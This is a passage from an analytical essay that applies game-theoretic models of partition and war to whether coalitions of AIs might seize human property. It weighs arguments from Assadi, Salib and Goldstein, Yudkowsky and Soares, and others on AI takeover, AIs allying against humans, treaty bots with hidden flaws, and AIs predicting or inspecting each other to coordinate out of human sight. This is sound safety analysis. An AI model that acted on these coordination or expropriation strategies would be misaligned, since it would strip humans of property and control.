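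The main reason is that states in the balance-of-power model can transfer resources. The state with 100 could give 60 to the state with 90, which would then hold exactly half and not need a war. In the self-enforcing model, a threatened player can't give its power away, so it has nothing to offer.

For the same reason, the winners in the self-enforcing model can't take over a victim's strength. Conquerors of land usually can, which weakens the protection that fear gives the weakest. In the example with players of 2, 4 and 5, suppose the two stronger players could divide the power of the weakest, with 1.5 going to the player with 4 and 0.5 to the player with 5. Each would then have 5.5, and neither could expel the other, so the player with 4 would no longer have a reason to refuse. This is the rule of compensation, and it allows a partition that fear would otherwise prevent.

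But the weakest player might make an offer before the other two attack. It could give 0.5 to the strongest, which would then have 5.5 without fighting anyone, the same as it would get from the partition. The weakest would keep 1.5 and the middle player would gain nothing. So when land can change hands, a weak party's survival may depend on whether it can make an offer, and agreements that stop it from dealing with one power separately are especially harmful. Britain and Germany imposed such an agreement on East African rulers in 1890, when each promised to make no treaties in the other's sphere.

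Both models treat a balance among three strong players as fairly safe, but the historical record suggests it is less so. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* examines three periods in which three powers dominated a region: the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC, and China in the third and sixth centuries AD. It concludes that such systems are more warlike than those with two great powers or with more than three. The two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest, which fits the balance-of-power model, where each needs the other to stop it. But when one power declined abruptly, the others had a strong incentive to race to prey on it. A coalition that is balanced when it divides an outsider can therefore still break up later if a famine, a civil war or a bad king weakens one of its members.

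### Why rational rivals sometimes fight anyway

The coalition models predict who could be left out, but rivals still have to agree on their shares. War destroys lives and wealth, so there should nearly always be a deal that two rational enemies both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) shows this in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, then asks what prevents enemies from reaching such a deal.

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and x is the share that A gets. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p. Fighting causes losses of a for A and b for B. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer any deal in which x lies between p − a and p + b. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the total losses from war.

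Fearon illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

Private information is one obstacle to a deal. Each state knows more than its rival about its own army and willingness to fight, and has a reason to exaggerate both. If each player in the $100 example is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, so no split can satisfy both. Talking may not help. Before the war of 1904, Russia had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its army, and if Japan had explained its plans, they would have been less likely to work.

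The second obstacle is a commitment problem, like the one Fazal sees between the neighbours of a buffer state. Suppose B holds a territory that yields 1 a year. Each side values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the territory for ever is worth 10. A has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war now but will have an 80 per cent chance from next year on, and war costs B 1. If B attacks now, it can expect 60 per cent of 10, minus 1, or 5. If B waits, the most A can credibly offer is to leave it the whole income this year, because from next year A will be strong enough to demand 90 per cent. Waiting is therefore worth only 1.9 to B, so it attacks now.

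Both sides would prefer a peaceful deal in which A promised to stay moderate, but once A is strong, nothing would make it keep the promise. In general, B attacks when δq − p is greater than b(1 − δ)², where p and q are A's chances of winning now and later, b is B's cost of war, and δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. Fearon stresses that B can have this motive without fearing an attack, because it fears the peace it would have to accept.

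The third obstacle is a good that can't be divided, such as a throne. Fearon finds this less convincing, because states can usually offer money or something else in return. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem. Two claimants with equal chances of winning a war would both do better to toss a coin for the throne and avoid the destruction of fighting, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

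Powell finds that a large, rapid shift in power is the common cause of the main types of commitment problem. Powell also describes a separate reason for war, in which a state attacks because one war looks cheaper than paying to deter its rival forever. The neighbours of a buffer state could divide it for the same reason.

Fearon's basic result is about two parties. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that it can fail with three, because war can then happen even if everyone has full information and keeps their promises. In a simple example (not Gallop's own model), three equal states have to divide 90, and any two are sure to beat the third. Fighting costs each winner 10, so two states that fight together keep 70 between them. A division prevents war only if it gives every pair at least 70. The three pairs' totals would then have to add up to at least 210, but they always add up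 to 180 because each state belongs to two pairs. So under any division, some pair does better by fighting. If fighting cost each winner 15 or more, an equal split would prevent war.

A coalition dividing an outsider's land has this problem as well, because any two of its members may decide to leave out the third.

### Which obstacles a partition removes

Partition is best at solving commitment problems that come from a shift in power. Fearon interprets the old practice of compensation as a way to give rivals less reason to attack a growing state before it became too strong. Suppose two rivals have strengths of 100 and 80 and divide land worth 36. If the first takes 20 and the second 16, they end up with 120 and 96. The ratio between them is the same as before, so neither has to rely on the other's promises about the future.

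Partitioning a third party's land also helps when rival powers can't easily divide what they are disputing, because one can compensate the other with some of that land. Fearon notes that princes often bought, sold and partitioned land before the age of nationalism. Later leaders found this harder, partly because their own publics objected.

Compensation does much less to solve the problem of private information. The partners can see who holds which province, but not how hard a rival would have fought for a bigger share. Compensation may even make this worse, because a power that gets a share for its ability to spoil the deal has a strong incentive to look more dangerous than it is.

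The solution may not last either, because land can be a source of strength, and conceding it can make the next demand more likely to succeed. In 1939 Stalin asked Finland for some small islands, which he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it believed he would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked, starting a war that neither country had wanted.

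Fearon's model also explains why the excluded party can end up with nothing. Suppose a coalition has a 95 per cent chance of beating a weak state, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the land's value by fighting. The coalition will accept anything above 85 per cent of the land. The weak state expects war to leave it worse off than surrendering all the land, so it might give up all of it. A peaceful bargain could leave it with anything between 0 and 15 per cent, and the upper limit depends mostly on the losses it can inflict on the coalition in a war.

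### How well the models fit Poland

Army size is a crude first measure of strength. In very round numbers, Russia had 300,000 soldiers in the early 1770s, Austria 200,000, Prussia 160,000 and Poland fewer than 20,000. Austria and Prussia together had 360,000, while Russia and Poland had 320,000, so Poland was inessential. It would have needed about 60,000 soldiers to matter. The self-enforcing model gives the same answer, because Poland was too weak to make a stable partner for Austria and Prussia against Russia, and the three monarchies were well enough matched to survive together. Both models therefore correctly predict the result of 1772.

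Models of coalitions dividing an outsider's wealth don't explain why Poland was first partitioned in 1772. Poland had kept its army below about 25,000 since 1717, so its neighbours could have divided it half a century earlier. For most of that time Russia controlled the whole country informally and had no wish to share it. Fearon's theory explains the timing better. Russia's victories on the Danube threatened to make it much stronger very quickly, which gave Austria a reason to fight before that happened. Russia could give up those gains and take Polish land instead.

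The second partition fits the models less well. The Sejm that opened in 1788 voted to raise an army of 100,000, and by 1792 Poland had perhaps 60,000 soldiers. On the figures from the 1770s, an army that size would have made Poland essential, or nearly so. The self-enforcing model would also predict that Austria, Prussia and Poland would combine against Russia. Prussia did ally with Poland in 1790, but then changed sides and took Polish land. The neighbours' armies had also grown by then, so the 1770s figures can't settle much. The models clearly leave out that Austria and Prussia were busy fighting France, and that their soldiers on the Rhine were of little use in Poland.

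In 1793 Russia and Prussia also left Austria out when they divided Polish land, as Gallop's argument suggests a pair might. Austria got no share, but it lost no land of its own. The self-enforcing model doesn't cover this case, because in it every player outside the coalition loses everything.

As both models predict for a balanced group, none of the three monarchies was itself partitioned as Poland had been. Prussia came close in 1807, after France had beaten it. At Tilsit, Napoleon took about half its territory, including most of its Polish gains, and Russia, Prussia's ally until then, accepted the district of Białystok from those gains. This happened because a new power had upset the balance and Prussia's abrupt decline had left it vulnerable, not because of the partition.

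### What the models leave out

The basic versions of both models leave out production. They treat wealth as a fixed amount, so taking it changes only who has it. This is a fair approximation for a salt mine but not for a trading city whose merchants can leave. The models also ignore the possibility that weakening property rights would hurt the strong in their own dealings. Ordeshook and colleagues extend their basic theory to cover economic growth, preventive war, the costs of war and geography.

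These examples assume that conquest costs nothing. If three states split 30 equally, each gains 10, so they will attack if an army costs each of them 4 but not if it costs 12. An inessential outsider can therefore survive if it is expensive enough to defeat. Ethiopia survived this way at Adwa, though a quarrel among the Europeans also helped.

Resistance can continue after the conquest and make the land worth less to its new owners, which weakens the motive for dividing it. But this doesn't bring back the partners' fear of being the next victim, because they remain about as evenly matched as before when they all gain less.

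Players in both models care only about their own resources and survival. But even a ruler with a conscience could not stop a partition by staying out if any two of the strong states could win without the third, and would lose a share by doing so. Maria Theresa was in roughly this position in 1772.

Neither model includes an enforced law. If every state punished any seizure of land, however weak the victim, a winning coalition would have to weigh the punishment against the land it would gain. The African pledge of 1964 worked a little like this among the governments that had signed it.

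The players in these models also differ only in strength. The doctrine of discovery and the standard of civilisation set outsiders apart in other ways, so the great powers could take their land with less fear of being next than the models would suggest.

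## Would digital minds' need for secure property protect what humans own?

The basic coalition models leave out production, which depends on secure property. People build factories and lend money only if they expect to keep what they own. Several writers think this could protect humans, because AIs that owned property would need property rights to be secure.

### Hanson's retirees and Grace's question

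In 2009, Robin Hanson argued that people should judge future robots as they would judge a new country to live in. Most people who had to leave their own country would want a place where they could trade, buy things cheaply and not fear theft, and would care much less about the inhabitants' values. While robots are about as capable as humans, they should be productive and law-abiding partners. Once robots are far more capable, humans will be like people choosing a country to retire in. They will have little to sell, but they can live well on their savings if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects humans.

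Hanson makes a more specific proposal in a later post, *Chalmers Reply #2*, which answers the philosopher David Chalmers. He wants courts to enforce contracts in which an older generation saves for its retirement and pays a younger one to stay loyal to it. He argues that if such contracts became common enough, later generations would hesitate to break them, because other contracts might then fail too. Chalmers had hoped for AI systems with provably good values, and Hanson thinks contracts are a far easier goal.

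One commenter under that post imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. Humans born later would have to pay for air. The commenter added that hyperinflation could wipe out human savings. The AIs would break no contract in either case. Leopold's government took the Congo's forests in a similar way, by defining them as vacant. So a shared law protects humans much less if AIs alone write it.

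Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, at first doubted Hanson and then partly changed her mind. Her doubt was that an AI seemed to have every reason to take property it could use much better than its human owner. She then pointed out that this reasoning considers only one AI facing one person. In a large group, law works because everyone commits in advance to side with the victim, so anyone who robs the weak has to face the majority. Grace then asked what keeps that majority from changing its mind and robbing the weak together.

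She found two reasons that should apply to AIs as much as to humans. Recruiting a majority is dangerous because anyone the plotters approach might report them. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier to organise, which should make many members of the majority worry about being the next victims. Two other reasons, compassion and conformity, might apply only to humans.

Grace also saw how both general reasons could fail. If an obvious line divides society, plotters can guess who will join them without asking. They can also treat their victims as a special case and expect that no one else will be robbed. Grace therefore thought humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, all under one set of laws.

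### Assadi's case for giving AIs property

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs, developed the argument in a post last edited in January 2026. Assadi thinks AIs with lasting goals should have the right to earn wages and own property, because an AI that owns nothing has little to lose in a revolt, while one with savings and trading partners would risk losing them.

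Assadi's main example is Alaska. Everything there, apart from federal property, is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each person in the other states. Those states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and take it, and they would easily win a war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason they don't take Alaska's wealth is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. People would fear being next, and even those who felt safe would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

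The historical evidence comes from War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918–21 that nationalised industry, seized crops and banned private trade. Assadi reports that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. The civil war caused part of this collapse. The Bolsheviks also attacked property in general, while AIs would be taking it only from humans, so War Communism is weak evidence of whether such a theft would frighten everyone else.

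Assadi's case doesn't depend on AIs having human instincts. Hunter-gatherers have had very little private property. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described bands that used ridicule, exile and sometimes murder to force good hunters to share their kills. If large societies adopted secure property because it was useful, AIs could keep it for the same reason. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work, invest and buy paperclips.

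For the AIs to drop the existing system, they would need another rule to agree on. Assadi considers three.

A single superintelligence that could take over alone would have no partners to frighten, and Assadi accepts that property rights would not restrain it. Whether one AI could get so far ahead so quickly depends partly on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If it doubles more than once, AIs that improve themselves can progress faster and faster. Assadi thinks recent data make this about 50 per cent likely, but the data come from years when computing power was also growing. During a sudden takeoff, AIs would have to rely on the chips they already had, so Assadi puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at only 5–10 per cent.

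Assadi expects gradual change partly because AIs learn skills in a different order from humans. The examples of tasks AIs couldn't yet do, such as booking flights, are quickly becoming outdated. But the argument depends only on a fairly long period in which AIs are better at some jobs and humans at others, so that AIs come to rely on human institutions.

The second rule would give property rights only to those who coordinate superhumanly well. Assadi replies that rational parties still have secrets and struggle to make binding promises, and that better coordinators don't usually rob worse ones. Amazon organises hundreds of thousands of people with software that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his stall. But Amazon has to obey a government stronger than itself, and AIs might not have to.

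The third is that only AIs have property. Assadi notes that most natural divisions don't lead to war, and asks why the line should fall between AIs and humans instead of between mixed groups of both. Denying AIs all rights would draw the line between AIs and humans. In 1804 Haiti's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the French who remained there after a successful slave revolt.

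### How much would the AIs have to fear?

A made-up example shows how strong the fear of being next would have to be to deter AIs from taking human property. Suppose humans own 1 per cent of all wealth and ten AIs own 9.9 per cent each. If the AIs take the humans' property and share it equally, each ends up with 10 per cent. But the theft also makes each AI more likely to lose everything later. With 10 per cent and a 1 in 100 chance of losing it all, an AI can expect to keep 9.9 per cent on average, the same as before. The theft therefore leaves each AI better off on average only if it raises the risk by less than 1 percentage point.

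| Humans' share | Each AI's share | Each AI's gain | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9.999% | 0.001% | 0.01 points |
| 1% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1 point |
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 10 points |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 50 points |

An AI gains nothing on average from robbing humans if the theft raises its own risk of being robbed later by an amount equal to the humans' share of property, however many AIs there are. This assumes that an AI robbed later would lose its loot as well. If it could somehow keep the loot and lose only its original property, the added risk needed to cancel the gain would hardly change for a 1 per cent share. For a half share it would be 100 percentage points, so no precedent could deter the theft.

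Economic damage can also make theft unprofitable. When humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, AIs gain nothing by taking it if the theft shrinks every AI's wealth by 1 per cent, even if nobody is ever robbed again. Alaska holds well under 1 per cent of American wealth, so taking it would be a bad bargain for other Americans if they thought the precedent mattered even slightly.

AIs' need for secure property would protect humans less during the transition, because humans now own nearly everything and AIs would have more to gain by taking it. At first humans will have other protection, since AIs will need them and humans will control the hardware. The danger would be greatest if humans lost that power while they still owned a large share. Assadi expects AIs to acquire most of the world's property by earning and investing, but humans would be safer if that happened before they lost their power.

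Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest how small the human share could be. They compare three ways to divide resources: everything to humans, everything to digital minds that benefit far more from each unit, or 99.99 per cent to those minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. For someone who wants the most total well-being, the third option is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. For ordinary humans, it may be more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could create astronomical wealth.

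Bostrom and Shulman propose leaving humans 0.01 per cent of resources mainly as a compromise between moral views, but so small a share would also make theft less tempting. An extra 1 in 10,000 risk of losing its own property would be enough to cancel each AI's gain. They also mention, with less confidence, a more generous minimum in which present-day humanity would control perhaps 10 per cent. Taking that share would gain the AIs a thousand times as much, so the temptation would be greater.

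Bostrom and Shulman also warn that digital societies might go through wars, revolutions and seizures of property much faster than human ones. If a country's property order collapses once a century, a similar order in a digital society where everything happens a thousand times faster would collapse about every five weeks. They conclude that humans would need extremely stable protections. Such instability would also weaken Assadi's deterrent, because AIs that already expected to lose their property soon would have less to fear from one more precedent for seizure.

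### Would an AI that robbed humans look like a thief?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the whole approach in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are not sure that there will be several comparable AIs. If there are, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for those AIs to treat the robbery of humans as a sign that an AI would also rob other AIs. People don't decide that a man is a thief when they see him take eggs from a hen in his barn. AIs could likewise consistently respect each other's property but not that of humans. They might also be able to check each other's intentions directly instead of guessing from past behaviour.

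This is a strong reply, because whether an act damages trust usually depends on the kind of victim as well as on the act. But a man who takes eggs from his own hen breaks no rule, while people would call him a thief if he took them from his neighbour's hen. The comparison therefore assumes that the AIs' law already excludes humans as owners. If AIs first acquired property under human law, that law would recognise humans as owners too, and the AIs would have to change it before they could treat humans like hens.

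Yudkowsky and Soares address such a change with a second comparison, a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They can't say when the humans there would take over, but they are confident the arrangement wouldn't last. They expect AIs to feel the same about a world in which "slow-moving, stupid primates are imagined to control almost everything on Earth".

The comparison is strongest as an argument against expecting humans to keep most of the wealth and make the rules. Assadi doesn't expect that, and the table above also suggests that such a world would be unstable. But the city's humans might not bother to abolish a small fund for feeding the mice, especially if many humans lived on similar funds.

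### Could AIs draw the line at usefulness?

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, objected to Assadi in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that Alaskans and other Americans are in similar positions, while humans who produce nothing would be very different from AIs that do all the work. He argued that the AIs could agree to cut out those who do nothing useful, and every working AI would be safe.

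Assadi answered that even today's best working AIs would become obsolete as AI progressed, but would still own what they had saved. A rule that lets others take property from those who are no longer useful is bad for anyone who expects to be in that position one day, and perhaps for any AI that would like to stop working.

Filan then supposed that the most advanced AIs never become obsolete and do 60 per cent of the work, while weaker AIs do the other 40 per cent. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike, or demand higher wages, if they saw the advanced AIs rob humans. If the advanced AIs own 60 per cent of all wealth and could take another 1 per cent from humans, strikes or higher wages that cost them about 1.7 per cent of their wealth would cancel the gain.

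Filan suggested that the advanced AIs could instead kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option human conquerors have never had. Assadi replied that weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own computers, which are easier to destroy than land. Assadi added that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple work. Bostrom and Shulman, however, suggest that an attacker who hacks a population of digital minds can replace them and leave the hardware intact, so conquest could be more profitable than it is among humans. Nobody yet knows which effect would be stronger.

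Filan also pointed out that if fear of setting a bad example restrains the strong, people who expect superhuman AI should already be treating animals better. Filan thinks vegetarians are more common among people who work on AI risk, but still a minority. Assadi answered that animals don't reciprocate by following a rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about the precedent. The second point is fair, but the prediction is about people who have thought about it, and most of them still eat meat.

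Another worry was that one theft could lead to others. Filan imagined that each AI had perhaps a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing someone's property, and that once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If 100 such AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would do it is about 39 per cent. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

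### What conquerors left to the conquered

Assadi's second argument is that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands and titles under the British and lost them only after India became independent. When some Mongols proposed to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead.

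These cases show that taking everything from the conquered was often a bad deal for the conqueror, but mostly because the conquered were still useful. Spain and Britain relied on local nobles to govern, and the Mongols needed taxpayers. Humans who live entirely off their investments would be useful in neither way. A better example for Assadi is the pension that Spain granted to Moctezuma's descendants. Mexico kept paying it after independence, until 1934, long after the family had stopped being useful to anyone. But the pension was tiny compared with what the Aztecs had lost.

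Assadi contrasts two American presidents. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to take up modern farming, which needed less land, and then give up the rest. Andrew Jackson broke treaties and removed the Cherokee and others. Assadi argues that removal was irrational even for a selfish government, because other nations learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. There is some truth in this, since the war to remove the Seminole from Florida lasted from 1835 to 1842 and cost tens of millions of dollars.

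But humans can take little comfort from the contrast. In the interview, Assadi suggested that Native nations might have needed about a tenth of their land under Jefferson's plan, and called the transfer of the rest a partly forced sale. Jefferson was also president in 1802, when the federal government promised Georgia to end Native title there. Assadi accepts that this policy was rational for the United States, though not necessarily just. By this account, rational AIs could also leave humans with a tenth of what they owned.

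Assadi treats Tasmania as the exception because the technological gap was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. AIs may eventually be at least that far ahead of humans, so the argument depends heavily on humans and AIs sharing a legal system before then.

### Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also argue, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), that AIs should have the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. But they expect peace to come from trade between humans and AIs, while Assadi's argument is meant to work even if humans have nothing to sell except what they own.

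They begin with a game that represents relations under today's law, which treats AIs as their makers' property. Humans and an AI with different goals can each attack or ignore the other. If both ignore, each gets 3,000. If one attacks alone, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack, although each would get more if neither did.

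A right not to be switched off wouldn't reliably solve this, because it makes AIs better off at humans' expense, and humans would be tempted to take it back. Contracts make both sides better off. In the model, each completed trade gives each side 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades each side has more than 5,000, so peace is then worth more than a successful attack.

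This result leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally mean more trades were needed, but if either side discounts the future heavily enough, no number of trades is enough. The discounted total never reaches 5,000 unless each trade is worth more than 99.94 per cent as much as the one before. With one trade a day, a side that values next year's gains at less than about 80 per cent of today's would still attack. An AI that expects humans to become useless soon is in a similar position, because it expects the trades to end.

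The argument therefore holds only if human work stays valuable for a long time, even if AIs become better at every job. Salib and Goldstein explain how this could happen using the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300 instead. An AI short of computer chips might hire humans for the same reason, since they don't run on chips.

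The argument fails if the AI is short of energy. Humans need energy to live, and an AI that uses it more efficiently would do better to take their supply. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that it would then have a strong incentive to let humans "starve in the dark". They also accept that rights could help an AI build power until it no longer needed peace.

They would therefore deny AIs some rights that humans have, including rights to privacy, to reproduce and to improve themselves. There are good safety reasons for this, since AIs can copy themselves easily. But it would also create separate legal classes for humans and AIs, the kind of division that Grace and Assadi want to avoid.

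### Which side does the history of exclusion favour?

History clearly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people can rob outsiders and still trust one another. Under the discovery doctrine, American courts took away most of the value of Native land titles while carefully protecting settlers' titles. Slavery lasted for more than two centuries in a society that otherwise enforced property and contracts well, and very few white Americans concluded from it that they might be enslaved too.

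When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation, roughly 40 per cent of the government's yearly budget. All of it went to the slave owners, and the people they had enslaved got nothing. Parliament paid the owners partly because members worried about setting a precedent for taking property without payment. Fear of precedent can be powerful, but here it protected only those whom the law already counted as owners.

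Humans would start as recognised owners, so the closest cases are groups that had legal rights and then lost them. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. Many lost farms, shops and homes in rushed sales. Other Americans kept investing as before, because it was clear who was being targeted and most of them knew they were not. The government paid partial compensation only years later.

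Some seizures did hurt the wider economy. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on Portugal, where the Inquisition took the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish ancestry. Foreigners couldn't recover loans from a partner in prison, so they became reluctant to deal with other Portuguese merchants too. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled tens of thousands of Asians from Uganda, where they ran much of the trade, and the economy declined badly.

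The victims in Portugal and Uganda were productive and closely tied to other people's business, while Japanese Americans were a small part of a huge economy. This suggests that robbing a group hurts other people mainly when those people depend on the group's work or credit. It supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on usefulness more than Assadi's emphasis on precedent. The harm to the wider economy didn't stop the robbers, since the Inquisition kept what it seized and Amin's supporters got the businesses.

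Assadi's argument could still hold for AIs, though it failed in these precedents, because AIs might not be able to draw such a clear line between owners who are at risk and owners who are safe. White Americans in 1942 knew they would never become Japanese, but an AI that expects better AIs to replace it can't be as sure that it will stay useful. And if AIs and humans jointly own companies, it may be hard to rob one group without hurting the other. The argument requires many AIs with different abilities, a slow transition, and a modest human share of property. If a few AIs pull far ahead, or if the law has always kept AIs and humans apart, the history of exclusion is the better guide.

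Assadi doesn't claim that giving AIs property rights would make humans safe. When Filan asked about the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement, Assadi guessed 5–10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

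## Would digital minds bargain as one group, with humans outside it?

Assadi's argument assumes that AIs would deal with each other much as people do, relying on laws and on each other's past behaviour. They would need those laws less if they could make binding deals directly. The comparison with partition would hold only if AIs could make such deals and humans couldn't join them.

### How AIs might make binding deals

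A present-day AI is physically a very long list of numbers called weights. It could give another AI a copy of its weights, whereas a king could not give anyone a copy of his mind. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds to check whether a promise is honest. A partner could study how the copy works or run it through many test situations. In the interview with Filan, Assadi agreed that simulation would be useful. Someone starting a business, for example, would like to simulate a possible partner in a thousand situations to see whether he ever commits fraud. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if AI minds were too hard to read, AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read.

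An AI that lets a rival inspect its mind also reveals its plans and weaknesses. Bostrom and Shulman describe a possible solution, which they propose for checking private computers. The inspector is a digital mind that has full access but reports only whether it found a crime, then discards its memory of everything else. Its source code is public, so both sides can check how it works. Rival AIs could use the same kind of inspector on each other.

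Some AIs might not need to make a deal with each other. Two copies of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, no matter who owns them, want the same thing. A million such copies would be one party to a negotiation, so we can't infer much from the number of AIs about how many separate interests there are.

AIs with different goals could build a successor together and hand everything over to it. In Dai's version, the successor's utility function combines those of its makers, for instance as a weighted sum. This doesn't guarantee each maker a share. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other wants stamps, a paperclip and a stamp take the same resources to make, and the successor gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and stamps a weight of 0.4. Each unit of resources then adds more to the successor's utility as paperclips than as stamps, so the successor makes no stamps. The AI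 that wants stamps should insist on a rule that 40 per cent of resources go to stamps, which is more like a treaty than a merger.

A treaty bot is an AI that the parties to an agreement build jointly to enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman expect that for many purposes it would have to be at least as capable as a human, because it would need to judge whether someone had broken a complicated agreement. Exact copies of the bot could enforce the same terms permanently.

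AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, explains how two states that distrust each other could switch to such a system. Each gradually replaces the AIs on its own computers with the treaty bot, while the other monitors the process. Suppose the two are equally strong and each has replaced 30 per cent. A state that breaks the deal has 70 per cent of its own infrastructure left. It has to fight the other 30 per cent as well as all of its rival's, so it is outmatched by 130 to 70. Once half is replaced, it is outmatched by three to one. This would do much to solve the commitment problem that Fearon describes, because the deal becomes harder to break over time.

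### Why humans might not be able to take part

Parties can trust a treaty bot only as far as they can check it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that joint construction fails if one party can't detect a subtle "Trojan horse", a flaw the other has hidden in the bot. They suggest that the less capable party could design the bot and the more capable party could inspect it. The less capable party would then know that the other had hidden nothing in the design, and the more capable party could find any hidden flaws. But this works only if the less capable party can design a bot good enough for the job.

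Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would fail both tests, since people would be unlikely to come up with a trustworthy design of their own or to tell a fair proposal from one that would cheat them.

Humans would have more trouble checking what AIs intend than AIs would have checking humans. Assadi notes that human brains can be scanned too, and *AI 2027* considers using AI-developed lie detectors on government officials, so AIs might find ways to check what humans intend. An AI might therefore have some reason to trust a human promise, while humans would have to accept the AI's promise without being able to check it.

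### Would AIs with different goals predict each other?

AIs might be able to cooperate without reading each other's minds. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a forum post, argues that bad reasoners go wrong in many different ways, while good reasoners think increasingly alike. Very capable AIs could then predict each other by asking what they would do themselves. Each would also know that if it decided to betray the others, they would decide the same, and all would lose. So they would cooperate and share the gains.

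The post compares this to three suspects whom the police question separately. Two of them know each other well, and each guesses which alibi the other will give. The third is a stranger, so his story doesn't match theirs. The two friends have nothing against him but can't predict what he will say.

This argument relies heavily on prediction. Two chess masters can predict each other quite well, yet each still tries to win. Prediction leads to cooperation only if the AIs think so similarly that one can treat its own choice as settling what the others will do. That is plausible for copies of one AI, but less so for AIs that rival companies trained for different purposes. Assadi accepts that an AI could cooperate in this way with a partner it knew well enough to simulate, but not with one it knew nothing about.

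The post also makes a more ordinary argument, which seems stronger. A tribe between two colonising nations that hate each other might make one of them a good offer of help against the other. But the two nations meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. Each can use the tribe's offer to get concessions from its rival, and the rival can make a better offer, so the two nations reach a deal that leaves the tribe worse off. Speed would increase this advantage for digital minds. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AIs think about 200 times as fast as humans, so while a human cabinet took a week to consider an offer, they would have the equivalent of almost four years to negotiate.

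A commenter objected that the real colonisers raced and fought each other much more than they cooperated, and that some Native nations did much better than others, partly because of which colonisers they sided with. The post's author asked how often the colonised ended up better off. The commenter claimed only that their choices made a difference, not that they usually ended up better off. Siam fits both views. Having two rivals as neighbours helped it survive, but those rivals settled its future without consulting it.

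Another commenter doubted that AIs could bargain, because many programs answer a single request and keep no memory of it. An AI that checks a patient's treatment plan and, milliseconds later, a building's structure has no time to look for allies and wouldn't remember them. This describes some AI services fairly, but the systems that could make deals are agents that keep records and work on long projects.

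### Assadi's doubts about perfect coordination

Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not so well that they would act as one, because neural networks are opaque "even to themselves". An AI with a copy of another's weights can run the other AI, but may still not understand why that AI acts as it does or whether it will keep a promise in an untested situation. So AIs would still face the secrets and unreliable promises that make bargaining hard for any rational parties.

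Treaty bots don't remove these problems, because an AI helping to build the joint successor might rig it to favour its own goals. The forum post concedes this in a footnote, but argues that humans manage to conclude treaties, so superhuman AIs surely would too. Human treaties often fail, however, and although the parties can usually renegotiate, an AI that had handed all its resources to a rigged successor would have nothing left to bargain with.

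Filan thought AIs would still have a large advantage over humans. Researchers can already see more of what happens inside an AI than neuroscientists can see in a brain. They can also record what an AI was trained on, and future developers could design AIs to be easier to examine. But Filan admitted that so far developers have mostly made AIs bigger and more confusing.

Assadi's point about opacity implies that only some AIs could exclude humans. If nobody can read AI minds, the AIs have to judge each other by past behaviour, much as people do, and they still need something like property law. If humans can read them too, directly or with reliable tools, they can check the AIs' promises and join their deals. Humans are left out only if AIs can read each other's minds and humans can't. This could easily happen if reading AI minds takes superhuman skill, but it doesn't follow just from AIs being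 digital.

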